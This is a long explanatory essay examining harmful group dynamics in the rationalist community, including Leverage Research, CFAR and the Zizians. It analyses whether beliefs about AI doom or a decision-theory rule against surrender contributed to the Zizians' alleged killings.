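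But Mike Blume was just as vulnerable when he came to Benton House, and the people there helped him. He now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health charities. One interviewee thought that early rationalists had helped each other in this way but then didn't do the same for newcomers, preferring the company of people whose lives were already in order. Brennan isn't sure, and points out that some people fared badly in the early community too.

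Anna Salamon's recollections give the interviewee some support. She wrote in late 2025 that, at least before the pandemic, many of the worst mental health crises had happened at the community's edges, in group houses where most people had no job. A critic of CFAR imagined how somebody might end up in such a house. A newcomer moves to the Bay Area expecting to learn to code within a couple of months, discovers how high rents are, and takes the only room they can afford. Six months later they have not applied for any jobs, and a housemate is offering to cure their procrastination with LSD. The hypothetical illustrates how high rents can leave somebody stuck living with whoever has a spare room.

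### Distrust of experts

Rationalists are proud of not deferring to experts, but this sometimes makes them more likely to follow a guru. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in both Leverage and LaSota's circle, explained to Brennan how this happens. People decide that mainstream science gets important things wrong and that they had better work things out for themselves. Some are not good enough at this and end up further from the truth than the experts were. Others realise that they can't do better alone and look for somebody cleverer to follow. "They do outsource their thinking to others," Taylor said, "but not to the typical authorities," because they have already ruled out the experts.

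Conventional experts make plenty of mistakes, but they have rivals eager to point them out. A person who has stopped trusting both the experts and their own judgement is very unlikely to notice when the new authority is wrong.

Deference alone usually does little harm. Many effective altruists defer to more experienced ones, and Brennan thinks this leads only to some badly considered views about charities. Deference is more dangerous when people act on what they have been persuaded of. Rationalists admire acting on ideas, which they call "taking ideas seriously", and they also value "agency", pursuing one's goals even by unusual or rule-breaking methods. At Leverage, someone who said during belief reporting that they did not love their partner might end the relationship, even if they were only briefly irritated.

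Brennan does not want rationalists to give up either habit, because they also led rationalists to sound views about Covid early on and to warn about AI before most people did. This is a fair defence, but Leverage's case is different. Anyone could check the claims about Covid against events, while someone who rearranges their own mind according to an untested theory may lose the ability to tell whether it has helped.

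### Long conversations and outside goals

Brennan found it most interesting to ask people what an ordinary day in their group had been like. People from the dysfunctional groups remembered talking, and one described tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip signalled that someone intended to let their comrades down later. Someone from Benton House remembered starting a novel, helping a person immigrate, and once scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok.

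Brennan concludes that groups stay healthy when their work can visibly succeed or fail in the outside world, and go wrong when they mostly discuss human psychology and each other. The table compares five groups on this basis.

| Group | How members spent their time | What could show them they were wrong | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benton House | Learning to program, writing, playing calibration games | Employers, readers and the right answers | Functional, though very demanding |
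| Leverage's Reserve team | Developing a cryptocurrency | Whether the product worked | More functional than much of Leverage |
| CFAR | Devising and teaching techniques | Outside volunteers, who tried new techniques for about an hour each | Sometimes blurred teaching, management and therapy, but stayed well short of Leverage |
| Leverage's psychology groups | Debugging one another for up to ten hours at a time | Mainly the members' own reports | Colleagues recognised them as the "cultier" groups |
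| Black Lotus | Building a camp, and discussing people's motives | The camp had to stand up, but nothing tested Dill's theories | Pride in the building work, lasting harm from Dill |

Some of the difference may come from who joined which group, since a team building a product attracts people who can already hold down a job, and a group offering to repair minds attracts people who feel they need that help. Leverage also disliked firing anyone, and moved people who were struggling or hurting others from one group to another.

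Even so, long conversations are probably harmful in themselves. According to Brennan, five hours of processing can make any quarrel feel both profoundly important and impossible to solve. Members feel guilty when they fall short and become suspicious of outsiders who do. A group with customers or a deadline eventually has to stop talking and deal with them.

### One place for everything

Leverage provided its researchers with meals and transport, handled their post, and looked after them when debugging brought on a mental health crisis. Each arrangement was convenient or kind, but together they made many researchers rely on one organisation for work, therapy, friends and romance, and some found themselves helpless when they left.

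The wider community unintentionally made this worse. At rationalist parties, people from Leverage had to defend or apologise for their employer before anyone would make small talk with them, so they went to fewer parties. Shunning a suspect group can cut its members off from the friends most likely to notice that something is wrong.

Leverage's research groups also kept their work secret from one another, so the steadier groups could not act as a check on the others, some of which began to suspect sabotage. Secrecy later made it hard to establish what had happened. In 2021, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure accused Leverage of deceiving people and threatening potential critics. He gave no specifics, saying he had promised confidentiality and now regretted it, and he advised readers not to take such accusations at face value until someone could back them up.

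LaSota could influence people who did not live near her. SFist's *Possible suicide cluster linked to Zizian group on top of killings* (2025) describes a San Francisco Chronicle investigation into two suicides and two mental breakdowns. Maia Pasek had moved to the Canary Islands with her girlfriend, hoping to start a rationalist movement there, and died in Poland. LaSota had been in significant contact with Pasek and allegedly convinced her that one half of her brain was suicidal. The girlfriend told the Chronicle that several things had probably contributed, including Pasek's general mental state. Jay Winterford, who had met LaSota at a Berkeley meetup in 2016, was living alone in a cabin in Colorado by 2020. She stayed in regular and sometimes hostile contact with LaSota and other rationalists online until her death in March 2021.

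Neither of them had an employer or a landlord in the group, but both were isolated, Winterford severely. Maximilian Snyder seems to have known LaSota mainly through her blog. Rules that keep work and housing separate would have protected people at Leverage, but not these three.

### A cause that outweighs everything

Several interviewees told Brennan that consequentialism, the view that only an act's results make it right or wrong, was among the riskiest ideas to take seriously. Dill's followers applied it to Dill. He had persuaded some of them that he was an extraordinary genius who would do great things once he stopped being depressed. If he was right about himself, any amount of time, money or emotional effort spent on curing him would be worth it for the world.

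Someone who thinks AI may soon wipe out humanity will find it hard to care about becoming a nurse or a novelist, but few people have the skills to work on AI safety. Those who don't may attach themselves to any project that might help, or conclude that their trauma or poor concentration is stopping them from preventing extinction and has to be fixed by any means. This leads them into the sort of conversations Brennan warns about.

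One person in the Chronicle's report went to prison for an assault committed during a breakdown. According to SFist, this person spoke of the "inherent stress" in concluding that everyone you care about will die. Salamon used the phrase "doomsday cult dynamics" when speaking to Beam (2025) for the New York Times article *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then She Started Killing*. The article's headline goes further than any charge against LaSota.

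A sense of enormous stakes can also distort how people judge small things. An interviewee familiar with the Zizians thought that when every act carries great meaning, an argument about who washed the dishes and a gunfight with the police can seem about equally serious. Leverage's researchers felt they were among the most important people ever to live, although hardly any of them worked on AI. A cause other than AI can have the same effect if members believe the world depends on it and nobody can measure their progress.

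### Taylor, Alexander and Vassar

Shortly after Zoe Curzi published her essay on Leverage, someone claimed on LessWrong that the established rationalist communities had excellent norms that prevented such things. Taylor (2021), who had been a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, replied in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that this was definitely false. She said that most of what people found shocking about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR.

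Taylor had a psychotic break in October 2017, while using psychedelics to try to fix several deep mental problems at once. She believed she was evil and had wrecked parts of the world with demonic powers. For days she was afraid to move in case she hurt somebody, and she spent one or two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She knew of at least three other people in the immediate social circle of MIRI and CFAR who had gone into psychiatric institutions. Another person, a man who had attended several CFAR events, became paranoid, attacked a mental health worker and took her car.

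Taylor attributes much of this to the atmosphere. Around 2017 the leaders of MIRI and CFAR came to expect human-level AI much sooner than before, and MIRI became so secretive that researchers were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on. When Taylor wanted to write a blog post estimating when human-level AI would arrive, people discouraged her, arguing that discussing the subject openly could make it arrive sooner. She suggests it was unsurprising that, after more than a year among colleagues who thought a blog post might endanger the world, she came to think her own thoughts could destroy it.

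Taylor also describes debugging at CFAR, much of it by Salamon, and says there was a clear hierarchy of who could debug whom. She had heard that debugging got mixed up with disputes over who should stay in the organisation. Brennan's picture of CFAR is more flattering but compatible with Taylor's, since managers could have used a technique on staff as well as testing it on volunteers. A CFAR instructor once agreed with Taylor that the point of the self-improvement was to become Elon Musk. Salamon later replied that some people had that plan, but that colleagues usually accepted those who didn't want to change.

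Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave a very different explanation in a comment on the post. He said Taylor belonged to a circle around Michael Vassar, who had run MIRI years earlier and had since come to regard it as corrupt. He said its members thought ordinary society was so corrupt and traumatising that people needed to "jailbreak" themselves from it, through tough conversations and often psychedelic drugs. He alleged that this had driven several people into psychosis, that the circle then discouraged them from seeking treatment, and that most or all of Taylor's cases involved people close to Vassar or LaSota. He admitted he lacked hard evidence for all of it. He also said he did not dislike Vassar, that Vassar meant no harm, and that many people worked with him without ill effects.

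Alexander then spoke to Vassar, who disagreed with him, and Alexander added an update. Both accepted that there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017 in one part of the rationalist network, and that Vassar had influenced some people there but might not have been a central member. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly started ideas that others spread, which Vassar still denied. One person who had suffered psychosis in those years also replied. They mainly blamed their own very casual drug use and said that even Vassar had told them off for it. This doesn't fit the idea that Vassar pressed drugs on people, though it is only one case.

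Rationalists were congratulating themselves on being saner than the people at Leverage, who had feared that colleagues could plant harmful objects in their minds. Taylor had a clever rebuttal. Some of the same rationalists believed that Vassar could make people psychotic by talking to them, or even by talking to somebody who then talked to them, and wanted to keep him away from others. Taylor argued that either people have such powers and Leverage was investigating something real, or they don't and the case against Vassar is a witch hunt.

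Alexander conceded that his position was awkward and somewhat inconsistent. He said he was not calling for anyone to isolate Vassar from his friends, but that the idea of a cult requires admitting that people's reason sometimes fails under another person's influence.

A simpler answer to the dilemma is that a friend needs no unusual power over minds to contribute to someone's psychosis. They can make it more likely by encouraging the person to take LSD or stay up all night, and make it last longer by persuading them that psychiatrists are dangerous. The thread did not settle whether Vassar did any of this.

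Alexander was right that somebody who fears her own demonic powers needs medical care. Taylor argued that Leverage had handled such experiences better, by discussing them openly. Her evidence was partly that she had not heard of anyone there going to hospital or jail. The panic attacks that some Leverage members still have years later are strong evidence against her. But Alexander's explanation does not clear MIRI. People in psychosis often have delusions about whatever already worried them, so Taylor's fears do not prove that MIRI made her ill, but they do show what she had been worrying about at work.

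In late 2025 Salamon listed the eleven full-blown manic or psychotic episodes she could easily recall in the wider Bay Area community. Five followed psychedelic or cannabis use, three did not, and she was unsure about the other three. One of the uncertain cases followed several weeks of broken sleep in an experiment during a Leverage internship. The list depends on one person's memory, but it suggests that drugs and lost sleep deserve at least as much attention as anyone's charisma.

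The LessWrong writer Zack Davis recorded and published a conversation that he, Vassar and Taylor had with the New York Times reporter Cade Metz on 2 October 2025. It shows how Vassar argues. Vassar said that the community had stopped thinking because "they got respectable", and that nobody else was thinking either. Davis told Metz that Vassar had set out in 2009 to make people saner, "rather than the doomsday cult it turned into", though Davis still believes the danger from AI is real. When Metz asked why it had become a doomsday cult, Vassar protested and told Metz that he belonged to a cult himself, the establishment. The conversation fits Alexander's description of Vassar's opinions, but it is not evidence that Vassar made anyone ill.

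### Who can exclude or warn?

Yudkowsky told Beam that the early rationalists had tolerated weird people. Futurism's *Dark Beginnings* quotes him adding that some of them turned out to be "genuinely crazy and in a contagious way among the susceptible". Tolerance helped attract people to the community whom others had turned away, and it is hard to withdraw when no one is in charge.

Every ban in the community has bound only the person or organisation that imposed it. CFAR stopped inviting LaSota to its events, and Alexander barred Vassar from the meetups for his own blog. A Berkeley community centre called REACH also banned Vassar, for what Alexander calls somewhat unrelated reasons. Someone whom every organisation turned away could still rent a room in a group house and start giving advice.

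Salamon has compared the community with a church parish, where certain people have the job of caring for the whole congregation and noticing small troubles early. She guesses that almost no rationalist sees this as their role. Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with AI. Salamon felt some of this duty herself until about 2017, and spent more than 200 hours dealing with other people's psychosis. She mostly gave up around 2018, when the community had grown too large to keep track of. By then she was also in conflict with Vassar and under criticism over Dill.

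She also thinks that the Sequences and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel told readers meaningful work was happening in one place, and that many who came had nobody looking out for them. Leaving newcomers without that support is the most serious failing the two cases reveal in the community as a whole. Established rationalists could truthfully say that the people in the troubled houses were not really part of the community, and Salamon observes that this is one reason those people went without help.

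Formal leaders would not necessarily have done better. Leverage had a formal leader, and CFAR had a committee to consider complaints about Dill. Leaders could at least have given newcomers a single warning and one place to report trouble. In the same discussion, CFAR's critic proposed that rationalists investigate every case of psychosis in the community, much as doctors investigate deaths. Somebody else objected that, unlike someone who had died, the patient could read strangers' opinions of their choices, and that people who had recovered years ago still had trouble getting grants and jobs. A confidential inquiry would avoid most of these problems, but somebody would need the authority to hold it.

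### What has changed

CFAR took some precautions before it stopped its workshops in 2020. Salamon says that after someone had a manic or psychotic episode at an early workshop, staff started screening applicants for signs of instability and warning some of those they accepted that workshops might bring on mania or psychosis in vulnerable people. They also trained instructors to look out for trouble. About once every three workshops, staff encouraged a participant to sleep more or skip some classes. CFAR later dropped one of its techniques, a guided dialogue between conflicting parts of the mind, because several cases had led Salamon to believe that it tended to harm people.

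Salamon wants CFAR to look after people during the new workshops and just afterwards, and to make it obvious that it is not taking responsibility for the whole community. She has also given higher priority to keeping CFAR from becoming a gateway to riskier "mental techniques" and the groups that use them. She admits that in earlier years she mostly didn't think to ask how CFAR's teaching affected the rate of psychosis in the wider community.

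One of Lightcone's organisers says it regularly bans people for bad behaviour and has excluded somebody from most of its larger events. The same discussion prompted him to add regular check-ins on how residents were coping at Inkhaven, a residential programme. Yudkowsky's tone may also have changed. Salamon thinks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, argues that AI is dangerous without suggesting that everything else in the reader's life is meaningless.

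Brennan advises people who are unsure about a group they belong to to treat long discussions of psychology and group dynamics as a warning sign, and a serious one if they are tense, last for many hours and mostly concern the members' own feelings. Brennan also recommends keeping work, housing and therapy separate, having several friends who aren't rationalists, and checking surprising claims with someone outside the group. Any long chain of reasoning that concludes that hurting people is fine, or that nothing else matters, should be distrusted, according to Brennan. Brennan also urges people with nowhere else to go to be cautious about joining a demanding group, which is the hardest advice to follow because that is when people join.

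Brennan asks the wider community to stay friends with people in troubled groups and not make them defend the group every time they meet. Brennan also wants rationalists to be honest with newcomers about their chances of getting a job in AI safety, and to stop treating those who can't get one as failures. The last suggestion is to talk more about "ethical injunctions", which are things you should not do even when you have a very good argument for doing them, with murder as Brennan's example. Talking about these more would take almost no effort, and it might have reached people like Snyder, who learned from essays rather than from housemates.

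Nobody has shown that any of these measures work. Lightcone's organiser struggles to think of a single severe episode in recent years among the people he knows, but he selects against visibly unstable people for his events, so he would be less likely to meet those in trouble. CFAR's critic compared the community to a martial arts school where students keep tearing the same ligament and the teachers say those students are prone to it. Taking the episodes seriously would mean at least counting them. The closest thing to a count is Salamon's list, which largely stops in early 2020, when she left the Bay Area and stopped hearing most of the gossip.

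## Did beliefs about AI and decision theory cause the violence?

Brennan blames the Zizians' violence on their version of decision theory, which required them to "always escalate when threatened". Several other writers blame the belief that AI may soon end the world. No jury has heard a case about any of the six deaths, so both explanations rest on blog posts, acquaintances' memories and prosecutors' allegations.

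### Timeless decision theory

Decision theory is the study of what makes a choice rational, and one of its standard puzzles is Newcomb's Problem. A very reliable predictor offers you two boxes, and you can take both or only the opaque one. The clear box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take it alone, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. Causal decision theorists consider only what their choice can still affect. Since the predictor has already filled the boxes, they take both, which adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take both get $11,000 on average, and people who take only the opaque box get $990,000.

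In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky proposed a theory that recommends taking one box. He treats the person choosing as carrying out a computation, and the prediction as depending on the result of that same computation. Elsewhere he compares this to two identical calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Anyone who sees 56,088 on the first knows what the second shows, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky concludes that you should choose as if you were determining the output of your decision procedure wherever it runs and wherever someone predicts it.

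*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) replaced this with a theory that keeps the central idea. One of its examples is Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at reading people will take the traveller to town only if the traveller will really pay on arrival. Once in town, the traveller has nothing more to gain by paying, but one who would refuse then never gets the lift. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend paying, so their theory is not a general argument for defiance.

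Few academic philosophers accept functional decision theory. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he thinks the theory is wrong. He says he recommended major revisions and the editors rejected the paper. But even if the theory is right, the Zizians' conclusion doesn't follow from it.

### "Never surrender"

A blackmailer who can predict how people will respond will threaten only those who would give in. People who would refuse therefore do better, and the post *Iran and FDT* describes this as one of the strongest formal arguments for never giving in to threats. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in a remark quoted in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), writing that a rational agent should always do at least as well as a rock, which cannot respond to threats. He made an exception for opponents who want to punish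 particular ways of deciding and will accept a loss to do so.

LaSota's circle apparently made this a rule for every conflict. *The Zizians*, Mojave's pseudonymous warning after the 2019 protest, reports that they thought surrender was never valid. They reasoned that anyone who gives in has chosen to be a person others can coerce, while someone who fights bitterly makes coercion not worth attempting. Their phrases for this included "nosell" and "collapse the timeline". Mojave grants that such reasoning is often sound, but objects that the group used it without considering who was stronger.

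Suppose that a person loses 10 by giving in to a threat, 100 by resisting a threat that is then carried out, and nothing if no threat is made. Someone known to give in always faces the threat and loses 10. Someone known to resist deters the threat with probability p and otherwise loses 100, for an average loss of 100(1 − p). Resisting therefore leads to a smaller average loss only when p is greater than 0.9.

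| Chance that a policy of resisting deters the threat | Average cost of resisting | Cost of giving in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10 |

The threshold rises with the loss from a fight. If resisting could mean death or life in prison, and we count that as a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, p has to exceed 0.999. The example also overstates the case for resistance by assuming that people who would give in always receive a threat. If they receive one only half the time, they lose 5 on average, and p has to exceed 0.95 even with the original numbers.

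A victim can also deter a blackmailer by resisting only some of the time. Suppose she pays him 10 if she gives in, and each of them loses 100 if she fights. If she resists at random one time in ten, he loses 1 on average, so he has no reason to threaten her. If he does so anyway, she loses 19 on average, compared with 100 for somebody who always fights. Some rationalists who accept the theory favour resisting just often enough to make threats unprofitable.

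### Landlords and police officers

Deterrence depends on the other person knowing how you will react and preferring to drop the matter. A landlord with a court order usually doesn't want to drop it. He wants the rent or, failing that, the land, and an eviction gets him the land even if the tenants don't change their minds. The deputies who carry out the order have no stake in the rent and probably know nothing about the tenants' views on decision theory, and more of them will come if the tenants fight.

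The economist Thomas Schelling described a milder version of this. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* quotes his observation that a firm can hand its debts to a collection agency so that it can't hear the debtors' pleas or threats. He also pointed out that a driver who has parked across a road leaves the next driver to decide whether to collide. The next driver gains no such advantage by threatening to ram him unless he moves. In an eviction, the state is like the parked driver because it has already committed itself to enforcing court orders against everyone. If it backed down whenever somebody fought, it would face many more fights. By the Zizians' own reasoning, then, the state should never give way to armed tenants.

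A traffic stop is an even clearer case. The officer usually knows very little about the people in the car, so the occupants' policy of resisting cannot have influenced the decision to stop them. That makes p close to zero, while resisting loses 100 in the example and could get someone killed in reality. Ophelia Bauckholt's visa was current, so cooperating with an immigration check might have done her very little harm, although she may have expected worse if officers found guns.

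Enforcing the law is also different from blackmail. A blackmailer makes a threat because it may change what the victim does, and has little reason to carry it out against somebody who will never give in. The landlord wants his land back and the officer has a check to complete, even if the person they are dealing with will never give in. Even someone who follows Yudkowsky's theory should therefore treat them more like falling boulders, since refusing to dodge boulders does not reduce the number that fall.

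A policy of shooting at officers would not have prevented this traffic stop even if every traffic stop were extortion, so the result of the calculation doesn't depend on what anyone calls the stop. LaSota's friends might argue that the state has no right to evict people or stop cars, and that an unjust law is extortion. Rationalists disagree about where deterrence ends and threats begin, and Yudkowsky's theory can't settle that question on moral grounds because it is meant to work for agents with any goals.

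### Evidence for the decision theory explanation

The best evidence for Brennan's explanation is that, before any of the killings, Mojave had described the belief in refusing to surrender and warned that anyone who tried it against a much stronger opponent would end up in jail or dead. This is more persuasive than an explanation fitted to the events afterwards. But Mojave disliked LaSota, and was only guessing that the idea explained why the protesters had screamed at the police in 2019.

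LaSota was interested in unbreakable commitments early on. *self blackmail and alternatives* quotes her essay "Self-Blackmail", in which she recalls keeping a file of written commitments and believing that if she broke even one, the file would lose its power for good. People who think this way are likely to see backing down even once as a permanent loss. But the essay is about promises to oneself, and the quoted passage doesn't mention violence.

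Brennan also points to Maximilian Snyder, who seems to have had little contact with LaSota before his arrest beyond reading her blog. She is therefore very unlikely to have deprived him of sleep or isolated him from his friends. If he killed Curtis Lind, as prosecutors allege, her ideas may have influenced him without the pressure usually found in abusive groups. But Snyder had apparently applied for a marriage licence with Teresa Youngblut, so he had a personal connection to the circle. Prosecutors also allege that he killed Lind to stop him testifying, a motive that doesn't require any interest in philosophy.

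The rule against surrender explains some of the incidents much better than others. It fits the Vermont shooting well, if Youngblut fired first as prosecutors allege. It could also explain the 2022 attack on Lind, who had sued his tenants, but so could ordinary anger at a landlord. It explains very little about the deaths of Richard and Rita Zajko, for which a family quarrel is at least as good an explanation as decision theory. No public evidence suggests that they had threatened their daughter, and her mother had texted an apology that day. Haberaktuel's *Zizians Üyesine Anne Babasını Öldürme Suçlaması* reports the prosecutor's statement that Michelle Zajko, who denies killing them, had been on bad terms with her family for a year.

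Other beliefs may have mattered more. Some people familiar with the circle's writings think its members acted mainly on the much simpler convictions that everyone who eats meat is complicit in an atrocity and that governments have no legitimate authority. These convictions would make it easier to see a landlord or an officer as an enemy, even without any decision theory.

### Other possible causes

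Beam concluded in The New York Times that the killings seemed to have less to do with ideology than with revenge and mental health problems. Several other explanations are possible, and evidence at trial could help distinguish between them.

| Possible cause | Reason to suspect it | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule against surrender | Mojave described it before the killings | Messages from before an attack, arguing that fighting would deter later threats |
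| Isolation | Some members dropped their old friends | Testimony that a defendant lost touch with friends first and took up the beliefs later |
| Sleep loss | Members tried to sleep with one half of the brain at a time | Phone activity through the night beforehand, and medical notes from soon after arrest |
| Eviction | Lind had sued over unpaid rent | Messages about rent and court dates, or an attack timed to a deadline |
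| Earlier arrests | The 2019 protesters alleged abuse by police and jail staff | Messages about that treatment, and similar reactions at other meetings with police |
| Mental illness | Competency has come up in two of the cases | Medical records and examinations from around the time of the killing |
| Loyalty to jailed friends | Lind was due to testify against two of them | Letters, calls or payments linking the accused to people in jail |

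Isolation and belief are hard to separate, because each can lead to the other. Anna Salamon described the people who left the rationalists with LaSota as "extremely vulnerable and isolated", according to WHYY's *A Vermont border agent’s death was the latest violence*. Brennan thinks isolation made the beliefs seem more plausible and the sleep experiments made people reason worse. Several of Brennan's interviewees said the main sign that somebody had become a Zizian was that they disappeared from the internet for a few months. But if someone accepted the beliefs while still surrounded by sceptical friends, isolation cannot explain why they accepted them, though it may explain why they kept them.

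The competency rulings reveal little about the killings, because they concern whether a defendant can follow the case and help with the defence now. A defendant could have been well at the time of a killing and fallen ill after two years in jail, or have been ill then and since recovered.

There is good evidence of loyalty, but most of it dates from after the arrests. WTOP News reported that LaSota told a Maryland court in January 2026 that she repudiated "any notion of protecting me from our codefendants", and that Zajko and Daniel Blank immediately agreed. Zajko has also defended Youngblut in her own filings. The Independent quotes one in which she called Bauckholt's death a murder and linked it to the later killing of Renee Good by an immigration officer in Minneapolis. Her statements suggest anger at the authorities and devotion to her friends, but these feelings may have grown during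 a year in jail, so the statements are weak evidence of what anybody felt in 2022.

LaSota and Zajko reportedly became close in 2022 through shared grief over Emma Borhanian, who died six weeks before Zajko's parents. Their grief could support revenge as a motive, but Zajko's parents had no known part in Borhanian's death. Ramer reported in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* that the authorities do not believe Zajko acted alone. If they are right, people with no family quarrel with the victims also took part, and their motive could have been loyalty or shared beliefs.

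These causes can also work together. A theory that it is rational to fight matters most to somebody who is already cornered, exhausted and angry. Such a person may attack instead of giving up because of the theory, even though it would not have led them to violence in a calmer year.

The trials may not settle any of this, because prosecutors generally have to prove what a defendant intended, but not why. Youngblut's case is the most likely to explore motive, because if a jury convicted her of a capital crime, her lawyers could present her mental health, her history and other people's influence on her as reasons to spare her life. LaSota will represent herself in the federal gun case, so the jury there may hear some of her ideas directly from her.

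### The part that fear of AI played

The Nation argues that fear of AI was the group's one constant, and supports this by quoting a critic of the Zizians who said that anything can seem reasonable if "the stakes are literally all of sentient life". In a post that Ingram quotes, Morris blames confident predictions of doom for convincing young people that they must take extreme steps to stop it.

But none of the killings was a step towards stopping AI, and the four people whom members of the circle allegedly killed had no known connection with it. The circle's only confrontation with people who worked on AI risk was the 2019 protest, where the protesters brought leaflets and turned out to be unarmed.

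The leaflet also contradicts part of The Nation's account. Mojave reproduces a passage from it that begins, "Two futures only? Extinction vs Utopia". The leaflet asks what would prevent a third future, in which an all-powerful AI served unjust masters. This probably reflected the circle's worry, as vegans, about an AI that serves only human wishes. Mojave adds that LaSota supported "Nuremberg Trials" for meat-eaters after the arrival of superintelligent AI. So fear of AI was part of the ideology, but it was linked to anger about animals, and the circle feared other outcomes besides human extinction.

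In July 2025, Salamon criticised how rationalists in general talk, telling The New York Times that there was an "all-or-nothing thing" in which AI will either solve every problem or kill everybody. Al-Sibai, in *AI Safety Advocate Linked to Multiple Murders*, quotes her as calling this "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". Her opinion carries weight because she runs CFAR, and so was criticising her own side, and because she knew LaSota and often went for long walks with her to discuss the risks from AI. But her comment was about group psychology, which she described as only part of the way toward a cult's, and she did not claim in it that fear of AI caused the killings. The leaflet suggests that LaSota's circle rejected the choice between utopia and extinction but kept the sense of enormous stakes.

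Salamon also gave Al-Sibai's source another explanation. She thought LaSota and her friends had wanted to be the "main character", found they could not be within the rationalist community, and decided to be main characters anyway. A person can want to be the main character in any movement with a grand enough purpose.

One of LaSota's own stories shows how the stakes could affect her reasoning. In a blog post that Mojave quotes, she wrote that she wanted a shower before work, but there were four ants in the bath. She did not know whether ants had feelings, but thought of them as possible people. She considered skipping the shower and decided that smelling bad at work would, given "the fate of the world and stuff", do more harm than killing them. In her reasoning, a remote effect on the world's future was enough to outweigh the deaths of four possible people. Ingram also reads her blog as arguing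 that she could best help prevent an apocalypse by ignoring conventional right and wrong.

On this evidence, fear of AI probably contributed indirectly to the violence. It brought LaSota to the Bay Area, where she met most of the others. It also gave her a reason to think ordinary moral limits were too restrictive for the situation, but neither effect explains the choice of victims.

The harm at Leverage Research came from psychological work, which shows that a group can go badly wrong without either belief. According to Mojave, LaSota taught that about 5% of people had one "good" hemisphere and only about 0.25% had two. She said that she had two and told nearly all her recruits that they had one. As at Leverage, someone claimed to know what was in another person's mind, and that person could not check the claim. This may have made LaSota's friends more willing to trust her judgement over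 their own, but such practices did not lead to killing at Leverage.

### Ethical injunctions

Brennan wants rationalists to discuss "ethical injunctions" more, such as a rule against murder however good the argument for it. The Sequences already include such injunctions. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that people so easily mistake their own interests for the greater good that they should distrust any clever argument for doing something terrible.

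The rule can be sound even if some arguments for killing are right. Suppose one in every thousand people who become convinced that they ought to murder somebody is right. If all thousand follow the rule, they give up one good result and avoid 999 murders. All thousand are convinced, so none of them can reliably tell from their own conviction whether they are the exception.

Timeless decision theory supports this rule. Under the theory, you choose the output of your decision procedure wherever it runs, including when you have not slept, when a friend has misled you, or when you are ill and don't know it. A policy of killing whenever the argument seems good enough will do badly across those occasions. The Zizians considered how their policy would affect the people threatening them, but apparently gave much less thought to how it would perform when they were wrong about the threat.

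The injunction answers the charge that belief in AI doom places no limit on what believers can justify, but it is a weaker answer to critics who worry about what unstable readers will do. LaSota was an avid reader of LessWrong and Snyder says he used to follow Yudkowsky, so both could have found the rule. A person who is good at arguing can also argue that their own case is an exception to it.

The rule is also weak because people disagree about what counts as murder. Somebody who sees an eviction as an attack can call violence against the landlord self-defence and believe they have kept the rule. To prevent this, rationalists would have to accept the ordinary legal view of self-defence, even if they had a better theory. Many of them joined the community because they did not want to defer to other people's views in this way.

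## Are such groups more common among rationalists than elsewhere?

Critics of the rationalists can cite Brennan's count of "perhaps half a dozen" small groups with very strange beliefs, which sounds like a lot for one community. But one interviewee defended the rationalists, guessing that they are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, just "more interestingly dysfunctional". On this view, bad workplaces, abuse and even murder happen everywhere, but people find them more interesting when they come with an elaborate philosophical justification. Brennan raises this as a possibility and doesn't try to test it.

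To test whether such groups are more common among rationalists, we would need a count of groups that meet a single definition, the size of the population they came from, the period in which they formed, and the same three figures for a comparable population. Nobody has put all of these together, but rough figures are enough to rule out some of the more confident claims on both sides.

### How many rationalists are there?

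The community has no membership list, so the only hard numbers are counts of survey respondents. The LessWrong census had 3,083 respondents in 2016 and 279 in 2024, but the organiser publicised the 2024 census less, so the drop is weak evidence that the community shrank. The survey of Astral Codex Ten readers had 5,975 respondents in 2025, according to *ACX Survey Results 2025*.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* estimated how many effective altruists it had missed by comparing its respondents with groups of roughly known size. For example, 613 respondents used the movement's online forum, which had about 1,522 active accounts, and 907 belonged to local groups, which had about 2,124 regular attendees. Both comparisons suggest that the survey reached around 40% of committed people. At that rate, its 926 highly engaged respondents represent a population of about 2,315. Including moderately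 engaged people, whom the survey probably reached less often, raised the estimate to about 6,500, with a 90% interval from 4,700 to 10,000.

If the Astral Codex Ten survey also reached 40% of the blog's audience, that audience is about 15,000 people, or about 60,000 if the survey reached only 10%. Nobody knows the response rate, and many of the blog's readers wouldn't call themselves rationalists, but 10,000 and 50,000 are reasonable low and high figures to calculate with.

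Which population figure to use depends on who counts as a rationalist. If Maximilian Snyder counts because of what he read, the other keen readers count too, which favours the larger figure. He probably doesn't count if the term covers only the few thousand people around Berkeley who know each other.

### Half a dozen out of how many?

The number of groups is even less certain than the number of people. Brennan withholds some names for privacy, so outsiders can't check the count, which also depends on which groups qualify. One interviewee described a kind of cult in which ten close friends share a house, draw the blackout curtains, take a lot of MDMA and talk about the implications of their ideas. Brennan says the community keeps producing groups like this and that most of them merely waste their members' time. The total could be well above six if they all count, but it falls to three if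 only the named groups that did serious harm are included.

Insiders also disagree about which groups count. The interviewee with the blackout curtains didn't think the Zizians fitted his description, but Brennan more or less thinks they do. Several people mentioned a man from the early days of the community, then said that it "wasn't a cult, he just did too many whippets" (nitrous oxide).

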